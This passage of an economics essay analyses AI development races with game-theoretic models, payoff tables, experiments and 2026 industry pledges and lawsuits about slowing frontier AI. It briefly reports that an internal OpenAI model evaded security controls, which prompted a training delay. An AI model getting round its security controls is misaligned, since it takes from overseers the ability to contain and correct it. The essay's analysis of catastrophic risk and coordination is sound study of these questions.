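If r is the chance of being overtaken, waiting for full information is worth (1 − r) × 81 − r × 40. Going now is still worth 50, so waiting is better only if r is below 31/121, or about 26 per cent. In an ordinary patent race, the loser would end up with 0 instead of −40, and the limit would be 31/81, or about 38 per cent. The limit is lower here because the danger is shared, and a laboratory that stays out no longer escapes the harm.

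The limit depends heavily on how dangerous the technology is.

| Chance of danger | Go now | Wait and not be overtaken | Be overtaken | Highest acceptable chance of being overtaken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 85 | 87.3 | −12 | 2% |
| 5% | 75 | 85.5 | −20 | 10% |
| 10% | 50 | 81 | −40 | 26% |
| 20% | 0 | 72 | −80 | 47% |
| 30% | −50 | 63 | −120 | 62% |

A laboratory that puts the danger at 3 per cent would wait for one period if it were alone. With a rival, it would wait only if it were almost certain that the rival would wait too. If the danger is put at 30 per cent, a lone developer that could not wait would never go ahead, because it would lose 50 on average. With the same estimate of the danger, a laboratory that thinks a rival is more than 62 per cent likely to go ahead would do so too, because it would lose 120 if it were overtaken.

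These limits assume that research during the wait would reveal every real danger. If it would reveal only half of them, waiting at a 10 per cent risk is worth 63 instead of 81, and the acceptable chance of being overtaken falls from 26 to about 13 per cent. Delay is therefore hardest to justify when research is weak and rivals are fast. The same research programme might justify a delay for a laboratory with a two-year lead but not for one with a two-month lead.

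A larger possible loss has the opposite effect. With a loss of 4,000 and a 10 per cent risk, going now is worth −310 and being overtaken is worth −400, so waiting is better as long as the chance of being overtaken is below about 81 per cent. With a loss of 40,000, the limit rises to about 98 per cent. But if the rival is certain to move, the laboratory should still go first in all these cases, because going first is worth 90 more than being overtaken. That difference is the expected prize, and it stays the same whatever the size of the loss.

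### When the catastrophe drops out

Tan builds an entire model on this last comparison. Two players, which he takes to be the United States and China, compete to deploy AGI. V is the value of the system to its owner, I the cost of the investment, π the probability that the system is safe, and D the cost of a catastrophe to each player. S is the share of the prize that goes to whoever comes second. The payoffs are:

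- Leader: (1 − S) × π × V − (1 − π) × D − I
- Follower: S × π × V − (1 − π) × D

The catastrophe term, (1 − π) × D, is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a player subtracts one from the other to compare leading with following. Leading is better than following once V exceeds I/((1 − 2S) × π), which Tan calls the preemption threshold. Leading has a positive payoff once V exceeds the survival threshold, (I + (1 − π) × D)/((1 − S) × π). Tan adds a third threshold for a social planner, who sums both players' payoffs and so counts the catastrophe twice.

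Suppose the investment costs 10, the system is safe with probability 0.8, and the follower gets nothing.

| Cost of catastrophe to each player | Preemption threshold | Survival threshold | Planner's threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 12.5 | 62.5 | 112.5 |
| 400 | 12.5 | 112.5 | 212.5 |

Tan calls the range between the preemption and survival thresholds the suicide region. If V is 60 and D, the loss from a catastrophe, is 400, the leader expects 48 − 80 − 10 = −42 and the follower expects −80. Both players would prefer that nobody deployed, but each would rather lead than follow. Only the survival threshold rises with D, so the region grows as the catastrophe gets worse. (Tan's formal statement subtracts the thresholds in the wrong order, which reverses the sign, but his explanation describes the gap correctly.) He concludes that even a limited disaster would not deter the players, because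 the prize for coming first would remain.

The region grows as D rises because more of the deployments have a negative expected value. The players make the same deployments as before, since the preemption threshold stays at 12.5.

The cancellation depends on the rival being certain to deploy, because the follower's payoff includes the catastrophe only if somebody else has deployed. If the rival deploys with probability r, a player who holds back and takes no later action expects a loss of r × (1 − π) × D. With D at 400, deploying becomes worthwhile at a value of 12.5 if the rival is certain to deploy, 22.5 if the chance is 90 per cent, 62.5 if it is 50 per cent, and 112.5 if the rival will also hold back. Tan's comparison with nuclear deterrence uses the last case. A country that does not strike first survives, so the cost of war raises the threshold for striking.

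Tan defends the assumption by saying his model describes a race already under way, in which each player treats the other's acceleration as given. He contrasts it with a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, which covers the choice before a race begins. They found that mutual restraint can be stable when the harm from a misaligned system exceeds the advantage of moving first. Whether the size of the catastrophe matters therefore depends on whether each laboratory believes the other might still stop, and those beliefs cannot be derived algebraically.

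The cancellation also assumes that both players' systems are equally safe, an assumption Tan himself relaxes. If a player thinks its own system is safe with probability 0.8 and its rival's with probability 0.7, and D is 400, going first prevents an expected loss of 40. That is more than the investment cost of 10, so the player would deploy even if the system had no commercial value. A difference of only 2.5 percentage points would be enough. Two rivals can each believe their own system is safer, although at most one of them can be right. Tan calls the extra incentive to deploy the saviour premium, and he sees it in how Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk have justified their companies' work.

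The same formula can also favour restraint, a case Tan does not discuss. A player who thinks the rival's system would be safe with probability 0.9 should deploy only if V is above 62.5. The possible catastrophe again affects the decision, this time giving the less careful player a reason to let the other go first.

Tan does not calculate an option value, which is the most important limit for the option-value argument. He states that waiting is worth "effectively zero" for the second mover, but leaves valuing the option to wait to future research. His thresholds compare leading with following at a single moment. Although the probability of safety in his model rises with research time, neither threshold includes the improvement a player would gain by holding back a little longer. The model shows that a player facing certain preemption should not wait, but not how much a player loses by waiting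 when preemption is only possible.

The result also depends on how much of the prize the follower receives. If the follower received 30 per cent of the value, the preemption threshold would rise from 12.5 to about 31. With D at 400, it would reach the planner's threshold if the follower received about 47 per cent. Tan proposes sharing the prize for this reason. He also proposes a financial penalty for unsafe deployment, but accepts that no company or country could put up a deposit equal to twice the cost of a global catastrophe.

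### When each would stop if the other did

In January 2026 an interviewer at the World Economic Forum asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if every competitor also paused. He replied, "I think so." Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed but said that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) open *Racing to Ruin* with this exchange and ask why two companies that would both rather stop might keep going.

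The two-laboratory example shows what the difficulty looks like when both choose at once. Suppose that if both go now, each has an even chance of winning the prize, and that if both wait and learn that the technology is safe, each has an even chance then. The danger is the same whoever releases it. One laboratory's expected payoffs, at a 10 per cent risk, are:

| Loss to each laboratory if dangerous | Both wait | It waits, rival goes | It goes, rival waits | Both go |
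|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 40.5 | −40 | 50 | 5 |
| 600 | 40.5 | −60 | 30 | −15 |

With a loss of 400, going is better whatever the rival does. The result is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both laboratories go and get 5 each, although each would have got 40.5 if both had waited. The earlier limit of 26 per cent favoured waiting more because it was based on the assumption that a laboratory that avoided being overtaken would keep the whole prize.

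With a loss of 600, a laboratory that expects its rival to wait should also wait, because 40.5 is better than 30. If it expects the rival to go, it should go too, because −15 is better than −60. Once the loss exceeds 495, the laboratories face a coordination problem, in which each will wait if it is confident that the other will. A worse catastrophe can therefore change what laboratories do, contrary to Tan's conclusion, as long as neither is certain that the other will go.

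Rivalry removes much of a laboratory's reason to wait alone, but it makes waiting together more valuable. The first laboratory cannot protect itself by waiting alone, since the rival may take the prize and cause the disaster anyway. In the table, the two laboratories together would get 10 by going now and 81 by waiting, so waiting together is worth 71 to them. That is more than twice the 31 that waiting was worth to a single developer, because each laboratory would now lose 400 in a disaster.

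Fudenberg and Koh study the same problem over time. Two firms advance their technology at the same speed until each chooses to stop, and a firm that stops cannot restart. A firm's profit rises with its own level of technology and falls with its rival's. The more advanced firm also creates a risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits. This risk exists only while the technology is being developed, as if reaching some unknown level would trigger the disaster.

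A firm compares the percentage by which a little more development would raise its profits with the rate at which further development risks the disaster. As long as the profit gain is higher even when its rival has stopped, the firm keeps going whatever the rival does. Once the risk is high enough, each firm would rather stop if the other also stops.

Fudenberg and Koh prove that the race has a ceiling if both firms see each other's decisions immediately. A firm that stops at the ceiling knows that its rival will notice and then have no reason to continue. The race also has a floor, at the level where a firm with no serious competitor would stop. With one illustrative set of values, the floor is at about 1.9 units of technology and the ceiling at about 3.5. If profits did not depend on who was ahead, both would fall to about 1.0. Competition takes the technology further than a firm without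 rivals would choose.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms know the risk at each level from the start, so they cannot learn more about how dangerous the next level is. The results therefore describe how far rivals go, but do not measure how much a pause for research would teach them. The model also makes the optimistic assumption that firms can prevent the disaster by stopping development. If existing systems remained dangerous, two firms that stopped together would still face some of the risk.

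### What each laboratory knows about the other

The ceiling depends on each firm seeing the other stop. Fudenberg and Koh also consider a delay before that news arrives. During the delay, the profits of the firm that stops first shrink as its rival advances, and the rival's development can still cause the disaster. If the delay is too long, one possible outcome is that neither firm ever has a good reason to stop, and the disaster is certain to happen eventually. In other possible outcomes, both firms stop.

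In one worked case, this endless race can occur when the average delay is longer than 15 units of time, which have no fixed length in months. If the risk of disaster were twice as high, the limit would rise from 15 to 35 under their formula. A more dangerous technology makes it easier for the firms to stop because continuing is a worse alternative. Tan's players do not respond this way because he assumes that a player who waits cannot change what the rival does.

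Faster news always helps a firm that is considering whether to stop first. But it can make things worse when the firm also doubts whether its rival would ever stop. Suppose two firms intend to stop on the same date. Each can secretly carry on for a while to check that the other has really stopped. If news travels slowly, checking means a long period of further danger, so it may be better to stop as planned. Faster news shortens that period, which gives both firms a reason to carry on and check.

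Fudenberg and Koh give an example in which each firm thinks there is about an 8 per cent chance that its rival is rational and would stop. If the average monitoring delay is more than about 2.3 units, stopping together is a stable outcome. Between about 2.3 and 0.6 units, stopping together is no longer stable and a firm still would not risk stopping first, so every outcome is an endless race. Below about 0.6 units, a firm can risk stopping first because it can expect a rational rival to respond quickly. A moderate improvement in monitoring could thus remove the only arrangement that worked, while a larger one could make a better arrangement possible.

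Tan describes a different way in which information can cause a rush. Early in the race, a laboratory that knows its rival is years away from a deployable system can safely spend longer on testing. But if it learns near the end that the rival is about to deploy, it may release an unsafe system to avoid losing everything. This effect depends on the winner taking nearly all of the prize, and it would be weaker if coming second were still worth something.

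These mechanisms matter because some earlier work left out the reactions that produce them. The 2016 model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, which Tan discusses, as do Fudenberg and Koh, focuses mainly on how the value of arriving first weakens the incentive to be careful. Developers in it choose only once how much safety to give up for speed, so they cannot stop, watch whether the others follow, and then change their minds. Practical monitoring would have to be judged by how fast laboratories see the information and what they do afterward.

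### How much speed the race adds

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to estimate the size of the effect. His model covers a takeoff period, from when AI can automate machine learning engineering to when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Three laboratories divide their computing power among customers, safety research and capability research. They choose the capability share once, while the safety share stays at 5 per cent.

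In this model, laboratories that slow down spend more months with dangerous systems but reach each new level with more safety knowledge. Gan defines the value of a month as the net reduction in accumulated risk from one more month of delay. He then asks how high this value must be before a laboratory accepts the delay.

For three laboratories acting under a common rule that maximises their joint payoff, the required value is 0.25 per cent a month, which is simply the rate at which they discount later profits. For a laboratory in a race it is about 8.3 per cent, or 33 times as high. The figure has three parts:

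- 0.25 points come from discounting.
- 0.5 points arise because each laboratory counts only a third of the risk that its own speed adds.
- 7.5 points come from the contest, since an early arrival improves its chance of winning the commercial prize.

In the base case, the racing laboratories put half their computing power into capability research and finish in 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. Under the common rule, they would put in 0.06 per cent and finish in 69 months, with about a 6 per cent chance of catastrophe. The laboratories would gain by agreeing to the slower pace even when the comparison includes only their own stakes and leaves out the harm to everyone else.

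Each laboratory's own research adds to the danger here, so one that slows down reduces the total risk even if the others carry on. In Tan's model, by contrast, the catastrophe cancels out. But the reduction is small. If one laboratory adopts the pace of the common rule, its two rivals cut their research share only from 50 to 35 per cent, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 per cent, about 27 per cent of the reduction the common rule would achieve.

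The number of laboratories also matters. When Gan holds the industry's total danger at any given pace fixed, two racing laboratories finish in about 28 months and face a 53 per cent chance of catastrophe, while four finish in less than 15 months and face an 81 per cent chance. As with Grenadier's firms, each additional competitor leaves less reason to hold back. Gan's laboratories would slow to the common pace if they all published their capability findings in full immediately, because none could then get ahead. Publishing everything is a very different policy from letting rivals monitor one another, and it would also give the findings to anyone outside the agreement.

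The exact numbers deserve little weight. The 18 months and the 75 per cent come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, and Gan sets the strength of the contest so that racing laboratories choose the 50 per cent research share that the scenario assumes. The model is therefore not evidence that laboratories race at that speed. If the takeoff lasted less than about 13 months, or if the full-speed risk were below about 11.8 per cent, no strength of contest would produce the assumed race. One might also doubt that any industry would cut its capability research to less than a thousandth of its computing power. If the common rule could delay the end of takeoff by at most 12 months, the chance of catastrophe would still be 47 per cent.

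The share of the extra risk that Gan attributes to the contest is also uncertain. If he removes the prize for speed first, that closes 91 per cent of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule. If he first makes each laboratory count all the risk it creates, removing the prize closes only 39 per cent. The two causes multiply each other, so no single division between them is correct. The contest's average share over the two orders is 65 per cent, but it falls to 44 per cent when the full-speed risk is 25 per cent. Even then, the common rule lowers the risk from 25 to about 4 per cent.

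All of this benefit comes from safety research done during the extra months. In Gan's base case, a year of this research removes about 64 per cent of the danger at every later level. If the laboratories learned nothing from it, an extra month would only prolong their exposure to the systems they already had, and they would have no reason to slow down even under a common rule.

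## Whether laboratories and governments can wait together

In the example, two laboratories that wait together gain 71, but neither can get that gain by waiting alone. Frontier AI has no single planner like Arrow and Fisher's who could make both wait, so either the developers would have to restrain one another or governments would have to restrain them.

### When restraint needs no enforcer

Abraham, Kavner and Moon's condition for stable restraint is that the harm exceeds the advantage of moving first, which explains the limit of 495 in the example. A laboratory that breaks an agreement to wait raises its expected prize from 40.5 to 90. This gain of 49.5 equals the expected loss from a 10 per cent chance of losing 495.

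Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, study whether such restraint could last. In their earlier model, a firm that stopped could never restart, and the danger ended when development did. In the new one, two firms can change speed at any time and can see each other's progress. A safety level, which represents the state of alignment research or the readiness of institutions, rises at a fixed rate, slower than the firms' top speed. While the most advanced system is above that level, and only then, a disaster that would end both firms' profits could happen at any moment. A pause therefore does not remove the danger until safety has caught up.

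In one of Fudenberg and Koh's illustrations, a firm's own progress at top speed adds 2 to the growth rate of its profit, its rival's progress at top speed subtracts 1, and safety advances at half the top speed. If both firms race, each firm's profit grows at a rate of 1. If both slow to the pace of safety, the rate is 0.5, so each gives up 0.5. If only one slows, its rate falls from 1 to 0, so it gives up twice as much.

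Fudenberg and Koh prove that these two figures determine which outcomes are stable, meaning that neither firm would gain by changing its plan. The table is based on the assumption that the rate of disaster is the same at every point above the safety level.

| Disaster rate above the safety level | Stable outcomes |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Both firms race |
| Between 0.5 and 1 | Both race, or both keep level with safety |
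| Above 1 | Both keep level with safety, and permanent racing is no longer stable |

In the middle range, the same technology can lead to a race or a slowdown, depending on what each firm expects the other to do. Fudenberg and Koh work through a case in which a firm with a small lead slows down until its rival catches up. If the rival then slows down too, both are permanently safe. If the rival keeps racing, slowing down is worth 0.3396 to the leader, compared with 0.3448 for racing throughout. The difference is only 1.5 per cent, but the leader will race if it expects its rival to keep racing.

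Faster safety research makes restraint easier. If safety advanced at nine-tenths of the top speed, the two limits in the table would fall from 0.5 and 1 to 0.1 and 0.2. A disaster rate of 0.3 would then rule out permanent racing, which is the only stable outcome at that rate when the research is slower.

The firms also need to slow down early. With a disaster rate of 0.8 and Fudenberg and Koh's discount rate of 3, their formulas imply that two equally advanced firms will pause only if safety can catch up within about 0.1 units of time. (One unit is the time it takes two racing firms' profits to grow by a factor of about 2.7.) If safety would take longer than that, both firms keep racing because waiting would cost them too much.

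Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that a firm sees its rival's progress only when the rival deploys a model, so a firm that breaks the agreement can build a lead before anyone notices. With the same values, restraint can hold with a lag of up to about 0.09 units if the disaster rate is 0.6, 0.35 units if it is 0.8, and 0.87 units if it is 0.95. If the disaster rate is above 1, restraint can hold with any lag. Laboratories that hold back finished models for safety reasons lengthen the gap between building and releasing a model, which makes mutual restraint harder to sustain unless they tell their rivals what they have built.

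These results come from a model in which both firms know exactly where the safety level is, safety research advances at the same rate whatever they spend on it, and there is no third developer.

### How people behave in such games

AI developers do not know which level of capability is dangerous. The economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg tested how this kind of uncertainty affects cooperation in a 2012 experiment on climate negotiations. Groups that knew where a dangerous threshold lay were able to cooperate to avoid it, but cooperation collapsed when its location was uncertain.

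A hypothetical example shows why this might happen with AI. Suppose one more step in capability is worth 15 to the laboratory that takes it, and two laboratories would each lose 400 if either crossed the danger level. If both know that the next step crosses it, neither will take that step. But if the danger level is equally likely to lie at any of the next 40 steps, the laboratory that takes the next step has an expected loss of only 400/40 = 10. It goes ahead, even though the expected loss to the two laboratories together is 20, which is more than the step is worth.

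Research that locates the danger level could therefore help rivals cooperate, as well as help each decide what to do. The standard quasi-option value leaves out the benefit to cooperation because it assumes a single decision-maker.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, July 2026) reports an experiment explicitly about an AI race. Participants played in pairs and repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player forward 1 step, while an unsafe choice moved them 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. Each unsafe choice also raised the player's chance of a setback if they won or tied the race, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. A race lasted at least five rounds, after which each further round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last.

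Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent, but found no significant difference. Participants' general attitudes to risk did not predict their choices either. Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. The clearest was that people copied their opponents. In the fullest analysis, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 1.8 times as high when the opponent had chosen unsafely in the previous round.

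The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just chosen safely, each step of lead reduced the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter, but this result was barely statistically significant and lost significance when the analysis excluded first-round choices. Among players who had just chosen unsafely, the estimated effect of being ahead reversed. Fernández Domingos and Han found these patterns after their original predictions had failed, so other researchers would need to repeat the experiment before anyone relied on these patterns.

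The experiment also provides little evidence about a shared catastrophe, because each player's unsafe choices endangered only that player. It is more useful for the question of waiting together that players copied one another, which fits the middle range of Fudenberg and Koh's table. If developers behave like these participants, either early restraint or an early breach could spread.

### The pledges of 2026

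In his September essay, Amodei proposed three steps. Each frontier company would give outside evaluators roughly the access that employees have. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for its rivals. Amodei described the outside evaluators as the key to verifying any promise to slow down.

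Altman agreed that the industry should pace frontier development and said OpenAI would also admit evaluators. Musk replied, "Dario is right." According to Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*, neither statement fully endorsed the plan, and Musk's did not mention any particular policy. Hassabis also expressed support. The leaders of four rival developers had publicly favoured slowing down, but the only specific commitment Anthropic and OpenAI shared was to admit evaluators.

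The later delays were decisions by individual companies. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model had evaded security controls. On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities, by at least six weeks. He said no incident had prompted the decision. The same day, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed shared safety standards and adjustable limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence.

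*A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (UA.News, 2026) reports that Anthropic continued smaller-scale research during its delay and would extend the delay if its security was not good enough by January. Dozens of engineers had moved from improving capabilities to safety and related work, and more than 100 other employees were following. This transfer could reduce the danger even if the delay achieved little.

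techtrenches.dev's *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, points out that nobody outside Anthropic could check either the original start date or the new one. The company had also disclosed a delay of more than a month in its stock market filing of 26 October. The blogger accepts that Anthropic probably did move something, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. But for mutual restraint, a rival has to be able to see the delay while it is happening. Outside evaluators could help if they reported quickly to other developers, or to an authority that all of them trusted.

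The same blogger had dismissed Anthropic's June pledge to slow down if every rival did the same, arguing that one rival never would. Fudenberg and Koh's result partly supports conditional pledges. In their model, each firm's readiness to race again deters the other from breaking the agreement. But a conditional pledge achieves little while rivals refuse to match it, or while nobody can tell whether they are keeping their own pledges.

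### Who could lawfully enforce a slowdown

On 18 September, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. They allege that the companies broke antitrust law by agreeing to slow down, and that this would make paid subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They want to represent paying subscribers across the country. They do not object to a company slowing down by itself, or to the companies asking Congress for regulation or an antitrust exemption.

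The plaintiffs accept laboratories deciding separately to wait, though rivalry makes that unattractive. They object to a joint decision to wait, which would be worth 71 to the two laboratories in the example. Amodei had foreseen this difficulty and asked the government for a narrow waiver covering certain safety discussions. Altman said OpenAI saw no need to wait for an exemption before starting work. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, said he would never agree to let such powerful companies collaborate under an exemption.

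By mid-November, the court had settled only a question about who would remain in the case, not whether a coordinated slowdown is legal. SpaceXAI had tried to separate itself from the other defendants and invoke arbitration, which the plaintiffs opposed (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). The judge refused the separation, according to a 16 November report (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*).

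A government could avoid the antitrust problem by imposing the delay itself. In his November essay, Amodei outlined a federal law that would include risk assessments, independent testing and speed limits. The speed limits include a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which an agency could lengthen, before a company may use a significantly more capable model to improve later ones. Amodei also wanted the government to be able to block the training or release of models that posed an unacceptable risk. An agency with these powers would be the closest equivalent to Arrow and Fisher's planner, at least for American companies.

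It was unclear whether the US government wanted that role. President Trump rejected the September proposals and called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. The White House later issued an accord with the industry, which Amodei said recommended steps similar to embedded evaluators. It also moved towards an incident hotline with China, but neither measure requires a developer to wait.

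Chinese state media were hostile to the September plan. Tom's Hardware quotes *China Daily*'s objection that "a global AI-safety framework that excludes China is not quite global". Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that *Global Times*, another state newspaper, called the plan an attempt to hold back Chinese AI through technological barriers. Amodei included China in his third step but also wanted to keep American export controls on advanced technology. Such controls might give American companies more time to wait safely but also make it harder to persuade China that a joint slowdown would serve its interests.

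### How much time the partial measures buy

Lifland used the AI Futures Project's forecasting model to estimate what Anthropic's proposals would achieve. A waiting period of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. Anthropic's own 14-day period, if it applied throughout the takeoff, would delay the first milestone by about two weeks and the second by about four. The six-week pretraining delay would delay dangerous capabilities by only two to three days.

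These figures are a model's estimates, not measurements of any actual delay. Lifland describes the estimates for the 60-to-90-day period as highly uncertain and thinks the pretraining delay figure is slightly too low. The estimate for the longer waiting period assumes that the rule begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. Amodei's proposal covers only models with significantly greater capabilities, so companies would have to wait less often and the total delay would probably be shorter.

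A waiting period applies again with each new model, so the delays add up, whereas Anthropic postponed a single training run and carried on with other research. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's view that six weeks is "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Amodei is measuring the delay to Anthropic's next model, while Lifland is measuring the delay to dangerous capabilities. Only the delay to dangerous capabilities counts as waiting time in the option calculation, so a company might give up weeks of its lead to gain days in which to learn.

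Amodei also says American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Lifland wants a slowdown of many years, so he concludes that China would probably have to take part. He recommends pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then trying to negotiate an international slowdown. If China insisted on racing, he would have American developers resume as slowly as they could without losing. Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

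Suppose the two laboratories in the example agree to wait, but a third developer has a 20 per cent chance in each period of releasing the technology and taking the whole prize. Going now is worth 10 to the two laboratories together. Waiting is worth about 49 if full information arrives after one period, about 19 if it arrives after two, and −2 if it arrives after three, in which case they should go ahead now. An agreement among American companies could therefore be worth having even if China stayed out, but it would not justify a wait of many years unless the outsider was very unlikely to catch up.

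### Climate and ozone

Other environmental problems also lack a single owner. For example, no government controls the whole atmosphere, and each country that cuts its emissions pays for a benefit that everyone shares. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) uses climate change to show how hard it is to cooperate on such problems. It adds that powerful actors are tempted to see the development of advanced AI as a race because it could bring them enormous wealth, power and control.

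Governments protected the ozone layer together through the Montreal Protocol of 1987. They agreed to cut production of the chemicals that were destroying it, and they restricted trade in those chemicals with countries that stayed out. Collective restraint therefore doesn't always require a single decision-maker. An AI agreement could use similar trade restrictions if most of the countries that make advanced chips refused to supply developers outside it.

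A country that stayed out of the ozone agreement could gain little more than sales of refrigerants and aerosols, which other products could replace. But in the two-laboratory example, a laboratory that breaks the agreement and goes ahead while its rival waits doubles its expected prize from 45 to 90.

Governments also have much less time to negotiate over AI. The Montreal Protocol was agreed in 1987, thirteen years after the first scientific warning about chlorofluorocarbons. If American developers are at most a year ahead of Chinese ones, an AI agreement that took that long would come well after their lead could have run out.

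## When the information comes only from building the systems

Waiting together is worth 71 to the two laboratories only because they learn during the wait whether the technology is dangerous. Arrow and Fisher could assume such learning because an ecologist can study a valley without flooding it. Critics of pacing object that frontier AI is different. If dangerous behaviour appears only in systems more capable than today's, nobody can observe it until somebody builds one, so researchers would learn nothing about it during a pause.

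In the example with a single developer, this objection removes all 36 points of quasi-option value. The value of waiting falls from 81 to 45, while going now is still worth 50, so the developer should go ahead. The objection applies even to a developer that has no rivals and knows the odds exactly.

When only building can reveal the danger, there is a reason to move fast only if going ahead already looks worthwhile. If the chance of danger is 30 per cent, going now is worth −50, going one period later −45, and staying out 0. The developer should stay out, and since no evidence will then arrive, it will never have a reason to change its mind. Someone who believes that the risk is high and that only building can reveal it therefore has an argument for a permanent ban. But the developer is limited to rushing ahead or never starting only if it must take the whole step or none of it.

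### Building a little to find out

Economists noticed this gap in the theory within ten years of Arrow and Fisher's article. *Flexibility, learning, and irreversibility in environmental decisions* (Miller and Lad, 1984) and a separate article by A. M. Freeman that year considered a planner who can discover the effects of development only by developing. According to the summary in *Testing Value vs Waiting Value in Environmental Decisions under Uncertainty* (Attanasi and Montesano, 2010), such a planner should immediately develop at least a small part of the land.

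Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value: Some Misconceptions Dispelled*, accepted this and thought it too obvious to need algebra. They called the two situations independent and dependent learning. For a technology, these correspond to learning by waiting, where information arrives over time while the technology stays at its present level, and learning by developing, where information arrives only when someone advances the technology.

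Suppose the developer in the example can build a tenth of the technology now, for a tenth of the payoff. This trial yields 10 if the technology is safe and −40 if it is dangerous, so its expected value is 5. The trial also reveals whether the technology is safe, and if it is, the developer builds the other nine-tenths one period later. This second stage has an expected value of 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 100 = 72.9, where the three factors are the chance of safety, the discount for delay and the share still to build. The whole plan is therefore worth 77.9. Waiting would be worth 81 if it could reveal the same information, only 3.1 more.

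A real trial might miss a danger. The table shows what happens if the developer goes ahead whenever it has found nothing wrong.

| Plan | Share of real dangers revealed in time | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Go now | None | 50 |
| Wait one period | None | 45 |
| Build a tenth, then decide | 10% | 48.7 |
| Build a tenth, then decide | 50% | 61.7 |
| Build a tenth, then decide | 100% | 77.9 |
| Wait one period | 100% | 81 |

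The trial is better than going ahead now if it reveals more than about 14 per cent of real dangers. This is the same share that a period of research had to reveal to justify waiting, because the developer faces the same choice as before about the nine-tenths it holds back.

Learning by developing can therefore be a reason to build less today. A developer who could learn nothing would build everything at once, but one who can learn from a trial starts with a tenth. Attanasi and Montesano find the same effect for land. They define testing value as the extra gain from being able to learn through development as well as through time, and show that it can lead a planner to preserve more land by developing part of it instead of all of it.

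Fisher and Hanemann thought the practical importance of dependent learning was an empirical matter that depended on whether development is the only source of the information and how much development it takes. They gave oil off the California coast as a case where a company has to drill to get the information. But they thought most environmental decisions were different, since biologists can study a plant's medicinal properties without anyone clearing its habitat.

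Frontier AI resembles the oil field more than the valley in this respect. Scientists can examine the plants that a dam would destroy because those plants already exist, whereas the more capable AI system that could cause harm has not been built yet. Research on today's systems is useful only if they resemble their successors.

Freeman assumed that any amount of development, however small, reveals everything. Under that assumption, the smallest feasible trial is best, and a trial of 1 per cent in the example would be worth 80.7. Fisher and Hanemann replied that if information accumulates more gradually, an intermediate amount of development may be best. A very small AI model is cheap and fairly safe to build, but it may reveal nothing about a large one.

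### Projects that pay for information as they go

Research funders often cannot tell whether a project will work until they have paid for part of it. *Funding Criteria for Research, Development, and Exploration Projects* (Roberts and Weitzman, 1981) studies projects whose costs are paid in stages and whose benefits come only at the end. Each stage reveals more about the final benefit, and the funder can stop at any point.

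Let C be the expected remaining cost and σ the standard deviation of the final benefit, given what is known today. Roberts and Weitzman assume that σ shrinks in proportion to C as the project advances. Under this assumption, the funder should continue if the expected benefit exceeds a cut-off m, which solves C = E[Y | Y ≥ m], where Y is normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The right-hand side is the average of the values of Y that are at least m.

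More uncertainty lowers the cut-off. With a remaining cost of 100, the cut-off falls below zero once σ exceeds about 125. If σ is 200, the cut-off is about −104, so the funder should pay for another stage even if the finished product would, on average, do harm worth 100. This is because the funder expects to stop before completing a harmful product, and a few possible outcomes are good enough to justify the cost of finding out.

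Robert Pindyck, whose book with Dixit set out the case for waiting, had already described when that case fails. His *Investments of Uncertain Cost* (1992) separates two reasons why a company might not know what a project will cost. One is that wages, material prices and regulations change whether or not the company builds, so the company can learn by waiting. The other is that the company can find out how difficult the work is only by doing it. If that is the only uncertainty, waiting has no value.

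- **Prices outside the company's control.** A project costs $3 now and pays $3.20, a gain of $0.20. Next period the cost will be $2 or $4, with equal chances. A company that waits and invests only if the cost falls expects to gain 0.5 × (3.20 − 2) = $0.60, so it should wait.
- **Difficulty that only work reveals.** A project pays $2.80 on completion. Its first phase costs $1, and there is an even chance that it will then need a second phase costing $4. The expected cost is $3, so the usual calculation shows a loss of $0.20. But a company that plans to give up if the second phase proves necessary expects to gain −1 + 0.5 × 2.80 = $0.40, so it should start.

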